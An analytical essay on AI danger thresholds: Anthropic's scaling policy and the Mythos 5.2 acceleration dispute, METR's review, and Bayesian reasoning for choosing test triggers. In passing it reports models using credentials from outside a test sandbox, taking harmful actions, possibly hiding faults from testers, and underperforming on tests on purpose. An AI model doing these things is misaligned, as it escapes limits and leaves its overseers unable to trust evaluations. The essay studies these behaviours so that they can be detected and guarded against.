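A laboratory might trust an assistant that could do harm but tends not to, just as people hire locksmiths who could burgle their homes. If it rejected assistants for ability alone, it would have to give up every good one, because the skills used to run models can also be used to copy them. A model's tendencies can also improve quickly from one version to the next. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Most of the scenarios could not be solved from inside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security,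 Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

The history of Mythos 5 is a good reason not to rely on such figures alone. When Anthropic released the model, it described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned in the system card that the model was sometimes reckless in pursuing a user's goals, but later said that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as in the incidents. In a re-enactment of the kind of task that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

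Rare misbehaviour is difficult to rule out even with an excellent test. If a model misbehaves in a proportion $r$ of its runs, the chance that $n$ independent tests reveal nothing is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If an assistant misbehaves in a fraction $r$ of runs, the probability that $n$ independent tests show no misbehaviour is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without misbehaviour, a laboratory can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below one in 1,000. Over a million runs, the assistant could still misbehave nearly 1,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same in both.

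A model can become better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises tenfold.

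For now, METR considers ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control, so it concentrated on ability when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects disposition to matter more as models improve. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehavior was easy to see, because a company that notices obvious faults may also notice worse ones. It would be more worried if a later model had far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them.

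METR thinks that ordinary testing before release can't show whether training has removed a fault or only the signs of it, and that testers need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out. Someone who defends judging models by their disposition could object that, by this reasoning, no behaviour would count in a model's favour, but METR's position is less extreme. Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, warns in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that future groups of agents could hide their actions better, so the next warning may be much less visible.

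Testers can establish that an assistant has an ability from a few clear successes, but to be safe it has to behave well even in situations nobody thought to test. Ability alone should therefore trigger precautions such as tighter security, monitoring and limits on access. The assistant's record of behaviour should then determine how much it may do within those precautions. A laboratory could reasonably give more freedom to an assistant that stops and reports an impossible task than to an equally capable one that looks for a way around it, but it should monitor both.

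## Company thresholds and the dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2

Several AI companies have written policies that tie precautions to what their models can do. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for autonomous AI research several times since 2023. In November 2026, it announced that its newest model had not reached the threshold. The next day, it announced that the company itself had reached it.

### From a pass rate to a rate of progress

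Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. For autonomy, that level was a pass rate on a list of replication tasks similar to the later RepliBench. These tasks were placeholders, and Anthropic replaced them within about a year. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests lacked basic elicitation, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best.

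The next version, in October 2024, had a threshold for autonomous AI research. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would conclude that it could not do AI research on its own. Anthropic also treated these tasks as a checkpoint on the way to autonomous replication, and aimed to have tighter security in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model could do them.

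This was sensible evidence for ruling out the threshold, but it was useful only while models kept failing. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at a little over five hours, in the middle of the range. By then Anthropic had split the threshold into a lower one, fully automating entry-level AI research, and a higher one, dramatically accelerating the scaling of models. In February 2026 it judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like.

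Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that fixed levels of ability were far more ambiguous than it had expected, because models could come close to a threshold without clearly passing it. The new threshold for AI research was based on a real-world effect instead of a test score. A model would reach it if it compressed two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

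Some readers thought this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole, which is much harder. If AI makes a proportion $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic's staff reported an average 12-fold productivity gain with the company's best internal model. Under the reading that Anthropic rejected, those staff would have passed the threshold long ago. But if AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast, and the other half, such as waiting for training runs to finish, takes as long as before, the whole job goes only 1.85 times as fast.

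*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the current wording, under which the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of progress that Anthropic will "observe or expect". For the second, Anthropic must compare the pace with both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

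A threshold of this kind stays useful as models improve, and a model can't pass it by memorising answers. But Anthropic now has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and their thresholds also came to be defined by a model's effects. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the lower threshold for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. It reaches the upper threshold if it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if for several months it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024.

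The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates and another for AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. The first level has no numerical threshold. A company whose progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 would be very close to Anthropic's threshold but well short of the speed in OpenAI's upper one. Whether it had reached Google DeepMind's first level would depend on how people interpreted "substantially".

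Google DeepMind's framework also covers instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out steps that would serve a goal of its own, such as avoiding oversight. A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation well enough and can act stealthily enough that, without further precautions, Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control.

This is closer to dangerous generality than any measure of research speed. An assistant that was excellent at AI research and useless at everything else could double a company's rate of progress, while an agent that was good at hiding and stealing but mediocre at research would barely affect it. The doubling doesn't require much autonomy either, since METR was told that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone. A laboratory can learn little about whether its research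 assistant is narrow from Anthropic's current threshold, though it could have learned something from the old replication tasks.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research much faster, but less than twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete task-based tests were no longer capturing improvements (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate there was just under a factor of two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

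METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

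METR wrote the review as part of a larger investigation. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is a ratio of two slopes:

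$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

METR's best estimate was 1.9, but the result depended on which models it included and how it did the analysis. The table also gives the figure Anthropic published four days later in the Mythos 5.2 system card.

| Estimate | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
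| METR, same data with other analysis choices | not given | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 | not given |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not be surprising |
| Mythos 5.2 system card | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 (95% interval) |

The 1.4 figure is a reason not to treat the 1.9 figure as settled. METR suggests that the two may differ because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Progress on work that needs judgment may have been slower, and if so, overall capabilities have accelerated less than the index suggests.

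METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This figure is much less certain than the estimate of the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and the interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But the twelvefold productivity figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR acknowledges that the newer self-reports are hard to interpret too. It also thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the speed-up of late 2025.

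METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. If METR is right, Anthropic also meets the policy's last condition, that the trend should lead to greater acceleration.

### Two determinations in two days

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In the system card, it judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this judgment uncertain. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and METR also thought full automation unlikely. However, Anthropic had told METR that the model solved a clear majority of the problems in an internal benchmark, where each problem represents about a month of unpublished academic work.

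The second route was much closer. In addition to the estimate of 1.88, Anthropic reported that 32 of 100 repeat calculations gave a factor of two or more. It had earlier described the trend as a single jump in capabilities, but now found that a lasting change of slope fitted the scores better. If models normally gain 15 points a year and then gain 28 one year, they would gain 15 again the next year after a single jump, but about 28 again after a change of slope. Only the change of slope is a doubling of the kind the policy describes.

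The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and added that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November, it removed the statement that no current model exceeded the threshold.

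Anthropic argues that it should count expected progress because most of its evidence lags behind events. A benchmark can measure a model's improvement only after the research that produced it is finished. A company that waited to see a trend across several models would be applying its precautions to research it had already done.

Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's direction. That is right but incomplete, because the system card also seems to apply a harder test than the policy does. In the card, Anthropic wrote that internal use of the model does not double the pace of its research progress. The policy's test requires only that total progress double and that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling, not that AI double progress by itself.

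METR's figures show how much this matters. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be

$$1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 1.18$$

times as fast. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. For AI alone to double the pace with the same 80% share, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate. The choice between these two readings moves the threshold by more than the whole width of Anthropic's 95% interval.

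Judging each model against the one before has a similar problem. Anthropic had assessed the risk from the preceding release as low partly because that model's effect on research was in line with current trends, but a model can be in line with a trend that is itself getting steeper.

The determination's practical consequences are still unclear. Under Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the stricter safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced much of this with public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published alongside it, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

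At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular alignment assessments. In the policy, Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them alone. On 10 November, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering a further update to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

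### The objections of Mowshowitz and Cotra

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, objects that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 itself as reaching the threshold. He argues that nobody can rule out a true figure above two when a third of the refits are at two or above. He regards the limitations listed in the system card as excuses. He also points to the words "observe or expect" and reasons that if Anthropic expected the doubling on 10 November, it presumably expected it on 9 November too.

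His statistical point is correct, but it settles the matter only if Anthropic has to rule the threshold out, as the 2024 policy required. The current policy requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling, and a best estimate of 1.88, with a one-in-three chance of exceeding 2, does not clearly meet either condition. His point about timing is stronger. Anthropic's expectations for its future models can hardly have changed much overnight, so the system card gave readers an incomplete picture even if every sentence about Mythos 5.2 was accurate.

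Mowshowitz also finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the released model to keep it under the threshold. METR had tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and Anthropic has acknowledged limiting some of the 5.2 models' skills in this area. But this is weak evidence of the motive, because a company might limit those skills simply to stop outsiders from using them to speed up AI development. Weakening a released model also does little to slow Anthropic down. The speed-up comes from internal models, which METR's report calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. Assessing each release is therefore a poor way to monitor the company's rate of progress.

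Ajeya Cotra of METR reached a similar conclusion before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Her claim is about Anthropic as a whole, so the system card's assessment of a single model doesn't contradict it. Anthropic's filing five days later partly confirms her claim, but she and the company still differ on whether the doubling has happened or is only expected. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

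### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did. METR was also free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

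Readers can still check some of the argument, because the index scores are public and they can see that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. But the details about bottlenecks, which a forecast of further acceleration depends on, are missing, and so are METR's descriptions of Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The second omission is serious because Anthropic based its determination on what it expects from those models. Anthropic has not announced which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

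The case also shows that outsiders could have worked out little without METR. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models contradict the idea that there was one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the company's public models could still argue for it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. That, he said, would add to the risk METR is worried about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its position under the policy.

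The concern that the details would help competitors is a good reason not to publish them, but a poor reason to withhold them from every outside body that could keep them confidential. METR has already seen most of the data, so such access is possible. A second evaluator or a government agency could examine the same evidence and report whether it agrees with METR. Mowshowitz goes further and wants the US Congress to demand the full report. For now, the public has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR itself considers this far from ideal.

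### An exact number and a noisy measurement

A company progressing at 1.88 times its old rate faces practically the same risks as one at 2.0 times. But precautions that depend on the threshold of 2.0 start only when a company reaches it, so a difference too small to measure may decide whether they apply.

More data would not have resolved the question in time. The upper end of Anthropic's interval is 2.28. To exclude a doubling, it would have to fall below two while the central estimate stayed at 1.88, so the uncertainty above the estimate would need to shrink to about a third of its size. If uncertainty falls with the square root of the amount of data, that would take roughly ten times as much. Anthropic could not collect that many results from new models before the rate of progress changed again. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more only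 six weeks before METR's report.

The baseline is another source of error. If the index rose by 15 points a year in the earlier period and 28.5 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier figure was 14, the ratio is 2.04, and if it was 16, the ratio is 1.78. An error of one point a year in the earlier figure can therefore change the verdict. Using an earlier baseline, such as the 2018 to 2024 period in version 3.0, could change the ratio even more.

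Numerical thresholds are still useful because they make a company's conclusions easier to dispute. Anthropic had named a factor of two and published the 32 refits, so Mowshowitz could point to a specific result and argue that Anthropic had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Critics of Google DeepMind would find that harder, because the company can always reply that an acceleration is not yet "substantial".

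Anthropic's policy had no rule, set before anyone saw the results, for an interval that extends both below and above two. Anthropic could have counted the threshold as met once a fifth of refits reach two, or only once half do. Mythos 5.2 would have met the first standard but not the second. The choice depends on whether a false alarm or a missed warning would do more damage, and Anthropic could have made it in April, when it last clarified what the threshold meant.

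## Which results should count as crossing a danger threshold

The laboratory with the supposedly narrow assistant can avoid Anthropic's difficulty with borderline results by deciding, before testing, which results would make it act.

A danger threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger precautions. Nobody can observe that level directly, so a laboratory also needs a trigger result, a score on a particular test at which it will act. The gap between the trigger result and the danger threshold is the safety margin. For example, if the laboratory fears an assistant that could carry out a month-long scheme, it might act once the assistant can complete 50-hour tasks.

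A company could instead limit the risk itself, for instance to a one-in-a-million chance per year of a given disaster. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider this more principled but harder to apply, because risk is difficult to estimate reliably. They recommend that companies use an acceptable level of risk to help choose their ability thresholds, and then base most decisions on ability.

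Tests of ability are indirect too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that testers can't check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with an AI's help. They can instead check whether the AI helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. The result is rule-in evidence if it makes a dangerous ability more likely and rule-out evidence if it makes one less likely. It seldom settles whether the AI has the ability, so the laboratory has to decide how probable the ability must be to count as crossing the threshold.

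### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant is dangerous. If the laboratory restricts a harmless assistant, it pays the cost of a false alarm, $F$, which includes any delay to its alignment research. If it fails to restrict a dangerous one, it pays the cost of a miss, $M$. This is the harm that the precautions would have prevented, minus what they would have cost. The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)F$ and the expected cost of not acting is $pM$, so the laboratory should act when

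$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Of Anthropic's 100 recalculations for Mythos 5.2, 32 reached its threshold. On the rough assumption that the model therefore had a 32% chance of having crossed the threshold, Anthropic should have acted if a miss was more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm (0.68/0.32). Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad should act at any probability above 9%.

Precautions differ in cost, so they should not all start at the same probability. $F + M$ is the harm a precaution prevents, so the rule compares the precaution's cost with that harm. The costs in the table are invented, and each precaution is added to the ones above it.

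| Added precaution | Extra cost | Extra harm prevented if the assistant is dangerous | Worth adding above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record and review everything it does | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Remove its internet access | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Stop using it | 12 | 20 | 60% |

A laboratory that thinks there is a 30% chance its assistant is dangerous should take the first two precautions and keep using it. It can do both without settling whether the assistant is dangerous.

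### How far a result should move belief

A test result is informative to the extent that dangerous and harmless assistants would produce it at different rates. Suppose 95% of dangerously general assistants and 80% of narrow ones would pass a replication test, since installing and running models is part of a research assistant's job. Suppose also that 70% of the dangerously general assistants and only 10% of the narrow ones would pass a test of long-term planning in an unfamiliar domain, such as running a supermarket's deliveries for a month. These figures and all the pass rates below are invented.

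Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a result on the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{narrow})}$$

If the laboratory starts with a 20% belief that its assistant is dangerously general, the odds are 0.25. A pass in the replication test multiplies them by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and raises the belief only to 23%. A pass in the planning test multiplies them by seven and raises it to 64%. If the assistant passes both, and the results are independent within each kind of assistant, the odds become

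$$0.25 \times 1.19 \times 7 \approx 2.1$$

which is a probability of about 68%. The laboratory should then act even if a miss costs only half as much as a false alarm.

Adding two more tests shows how a pass and a failure can differ in weight.

| Test | Narrow assistants that pass | General assistants that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, automatically checked software tasks | 85% | 90% | 21% | 14% |
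| Replication | 80% | 95% | 23% | 6% |
| Newly generated strategy games | 15% | 60% | 50% | 11% |
| Long planning in an unfamiliar domain | 10% | 70% | 64% | 8% |

Failing the replication test is stronger evidence that an assistant is not dangerous than failing any of the other tests, because almost every dangerous assistant would pass it. Passing it is almost no evidence of danger. Passing a planning test is better evidence of danger, because few harmless assistants would pass.

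The assumption of independence matters most when a laboratory repeats an informative test. Passing one planning test would raise the belief from 20% to 64%. Passing a second would raise it to 92% if the tests were independent, but would leave it at 64% if the second test only measured the same thing again. A second planning test should therefore use a different subject and scaffold and be written by different people.

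The starting belief matters too. After the same two passes in replication and planning, a laboratory that started at 5% would end at 30%, and one that started at 50% would end at 89%. People who disagree about whether an assistant is narrow can therefore still disagree after seeing the same results, although their estimates should move in the same direction.

A laboratory could replace some of the invented figures by deliberately training specialist models and giving them the tests, but it would need a fair number of them. If it tested ten specialists and one passed the planning test, the true pass rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. At 45%, a pass would multiply the odds that a model is general by only 1.6 instead of seven.

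### Which tests are worth running

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out when a doctor should test a patient before deciding on treatment. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above a higher one. A test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds, where its result could change the decision.

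The same calculation works for the laboratory. Suppose a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the laboratory should act when it puts the probability of danger above 33%. If the tests are free, the planning test could change its decision if it starts between 7% and 60%, and the replication test could do so if it starts between 30% and 67%. A laboratory that starts at 20% would gain nothing from running only the replication test, because neither result would take it across 33%.

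The replication test becomes useful after the assistant passes the planning test. The belief is then 64%, and failing the replication test would lower it to 30%, just below the threshold for action. Real tests have drawbacks, including the small risk that an agent reaches live systems, so they are worth running over narrower ranges of belief than these.

### When a failed test is not reassuring

In those figures, every failure counts as a lack of ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show the least a system can do but not the most. In its main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the weaknesses of one type in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

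The laboratory's conclusion from a failed replication test should depend heavily on whether narrow and dangerous assistants are equally likely to underperform. The table shows how the laboratory should update from a prior probability of 20% after such a failure.

| Assumption | Belief after the failure |
|---|---|
| Assistants always show what they can do | 6% |
| Both kinds fail 30% of the tests they could pass | 16% |
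| Only dangerous assistants do this, perhaps on purpose | 30% |

Under the last assumption, a failure raises the probability that the assistant is dangerous, because dangerous assistants would fail 33.5% of the time and narrow ones only 20%. A laboratory shouldn't relax its precautions after a failure until it has evidence that the assistant was trying, for example from brief training on correct solutions.

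More effort at elicitation might not be enough. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a system sharper than its tester can reproduce whatever the tester expects, however hard the tester pushes it, and that the remedy is to improve the tester. This seems right for a system that is deliberately hiding an ability, because the laboratory's best chance is then to get better at recognising the signs, such as failing an easy step after completing a harder one. But when a system underperforms without hiding anything, a better scaffold can help a lot, as the GPT-4 Turbo case shows.

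Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that failing a test is not strong evidence that a system lacks an ability. That is too sweeping for very weak systems. *Safety Cases* (2024) offers a more useful standard. It treats arguments from inability as strong when the margin of safety is large, and cites GPT-2, an early language model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Even for GPT-2, the paper says it is hard to rule out every danger from later improvements in scaffolds.

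### Leaving room for growth

A test describes the assistant on the day of the test, but the laboratory may not test again for months. If time horizons double every $T$ months and tests are $g$ months apart, horizons can grow between tests by a factor of

$$2^{g/T}$$

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. A laboratory that tests every six months should therefore set its trigger at the horizon it considers dangerous divided by about 3.2. The table applies this to a dangerous horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work.

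| Time between tests | Growth between tests | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 132 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 90 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 50 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 16 hours |

The margin should include the time it takes to put precautions in place. If tighter security takes two months to install, a laboratory that tests every six months needs a margin of eight months, which lowers the trigger to 34 hours. Frequent testing is the easiest way to keep the margin small, but full evaluations take too much work to run constantly. A short automatic test every month, with a full one whenever the score jumps, would be a reasonable compromise.

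METR used a margin of this kind in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and estimated how long the horizon of OpenAI's models might be by April 2026. The estimate included uncertainty in both the measurement and the growth rate, and allowed for OpenAI having used similar models internally before the release. The worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and it believed an agent would need a longer horizon than that to cause a catastrophe by replicating or automating AI research.

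The forecast covered only OpenAI. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was roughly 16 hours, which exceeded that worst case, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. A laboratory that judged the whole field by one company's trend would have been wrong within six months.

A danger threshold needs a separate allowance for measurement error. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Six months of growth would raise the central estimate from 12 hours to 38, well below the feared 160, but it would raise the upper end of the interval from 66 hours to 209. A cautious laboratory would act on the upper figure. It would then have a strong reason to pay for better measurements, because a narrower interval might let it lift the restrictions.

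A trigger also has to be within the range that the test can measure. METR's January suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so it could not have reliably shown whether a system had reached a 50-hour trigger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a theoretical model to study how testers should divide their effort. It recommends balancing tests near the current frontier, which track steady progress, with tests of more severe abilities, which limit how late testers can notice that a system has crossed a threshold.

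Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a "safety buffer" can fail. The dangerous ability may appear before the next scheduled test, which a wider margin or more frequent tests can fix. Or it may appear at the same time as the milder abilities that were supposed to precede it, perhaps because a single improvement produced both, in which case no margin helps. This second failure is a likely risk with replication chains, because a small improvement at each step can sharply raise the chance of completing the whole chain. The best protection is to put the least burdensome precautions in place before any test result crosses the threshold.

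Google DeepMind's framework relies on a safety buffer, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for not explaining what the buffer is or how it decides how often to test, so outsiders can't tell whether the buffer is adequate. The EU's code for general-purpose AI is more demanding about what a safety margin must cover. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies following the code must allow for weaknesses in their evaluations and for the chance that someone gets around their precautions.

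Naam would probably expect a 50-hour trigger to cause false alarms, since he thinks benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. If he is right, the laboratory should raise the benchmark horizon it treats as dangerous. It would still need the margin for growth, because the margin depends on how fast horizons rise, not on where they start. It should also be careful about applying a correction based on ordinary office work to hacking, where agents get quick feedback much as they do in benchmarks.

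### Requiring every marker or any one

A laboratory that runs several tests has to decide how many must give a worrying result before it acts. Suppose it has three independent tests, each of which would give a worrying result for 10% of narrow assistants and 70% of dangerously general ones.

| Act if the assistant passes | Narrow assistants restricted | General assistants caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test | 27% | 97% |
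| At least two | 3% | 78% |
| All three | 0.1% | 34% |

If the laboratory acts only when an assistant passes all three tests, it misses about two thirds of the dangerous assistants. If 20% of assistants are dangerous, this rule minimizes expected harm only when a miss does less than a quarter as much harm as a false alarm. Requiring two passes is best when a miss does between a quarter and about five times as much harm as a false alarm, and acting on any one pass is best above that. The laboratory should therefore be willing to act on a single good test when the danger is catastrophic.

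If passing any one test is enough to restrict an assistant, each test has to be a good marker. Adding the replication test, which 80% of narrow assistants pass, would raise the share of narrow assistants that the laboratory restricts from 27% to 85%. Counting passes works badly when the tests differ so much in how informative they are. Multiplying the odds for each result works better, provided that the tests are reasonably independent.

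By definition, dangerous generality requires both agentic skill and competence in enough domains, so the laboratory could instead act only when it has evidence of both. Success in any demanding test could count as evidence of agentic skill, and success in any harmful or unfamiliar field as evidence of breadth. For example, a month-long interpretability project would count towards skill, and a negotiation with strangers towards breadth. Long-term planning in an unfamiliar domain would count towards both, which is why it has so much weight.

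Anthropic's threshold for automated research combines conditions in a similar way. There are two routes to the threshold, which makes a miss less likely. A doubling in the pace of progress counts only if automation plausibly explains much of it, which prevents a false alarm when progress speeds up because the company has hired more people or bought more computers.

### Three assistants

Suppose the laboratory tests three assistants and sets the pass mark at 40% of the tasks in each test. The scores are invented. The last column uses the pass rates from the earlier table of four tests and a starting belief of 20%.

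| Assistant | Checked code | Replication | New games | Unfamiliar planning | Belief that it is dangerously general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code specialist | 90% | 70% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Games player | 35% | 20% | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| All-rounder | 55% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 90% |

The code specialist is the best researcher of the three and probably a true specialist. It can still install and run models, so the laboratory should protect its weights and monitor its use of computers. But the laboratory has little reason to fear that the assistant will carry out a long plan of its own.

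The games player is harder to classify. If its developers trained it on similar games, it resembles Cicero, and 5% is about right. If they didn't, its success has to come from some more general skill, and it might have failed elsewhere because it lacked knowledge of the other subjects. A few documents in its prompt could supply that knowledge, so the laboratory should add them and repeat the planning test before accepting the low figure.

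The all-rounder should worry the laboratory most, even though it leads in none of the first three tests. The average scores, 50% and 45%, barely distinguish it from the specialist. A pass mark of 60% would be even more misleading, because the all-rounder would fail every test while the specialist passed two. High pass marks suit a laboratory looking for the best researcher, but to detect generality it needs a mark low enough for a moderately able system to reach in an unfamiliar field.

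Whether moderate ability across fields is dangerous depends on how hard the tasks are. An assistant that completes half of a set of ten-minute tasks in every field is harmless. If the tasks take people a week, the assistant is already close to a 50-hour threshold, and the laboratory should restrict it now. Graded results, such as how many stages of a task the assistant completed, would help show how quickly it is approaching the threshold.

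### Fixing the trigger before the test

A laboratory that chooses its trigger after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason not to act. Suppose that it has five defensible ways to analyse a borderline result, and that each is equally likely to come out above or below the trigger. If they were independent, the chance that at least one fell below would be

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower. The problem can arise without dishonesty, because the people choosing the analysis may sincerely prefer the one that allows the product to ship.

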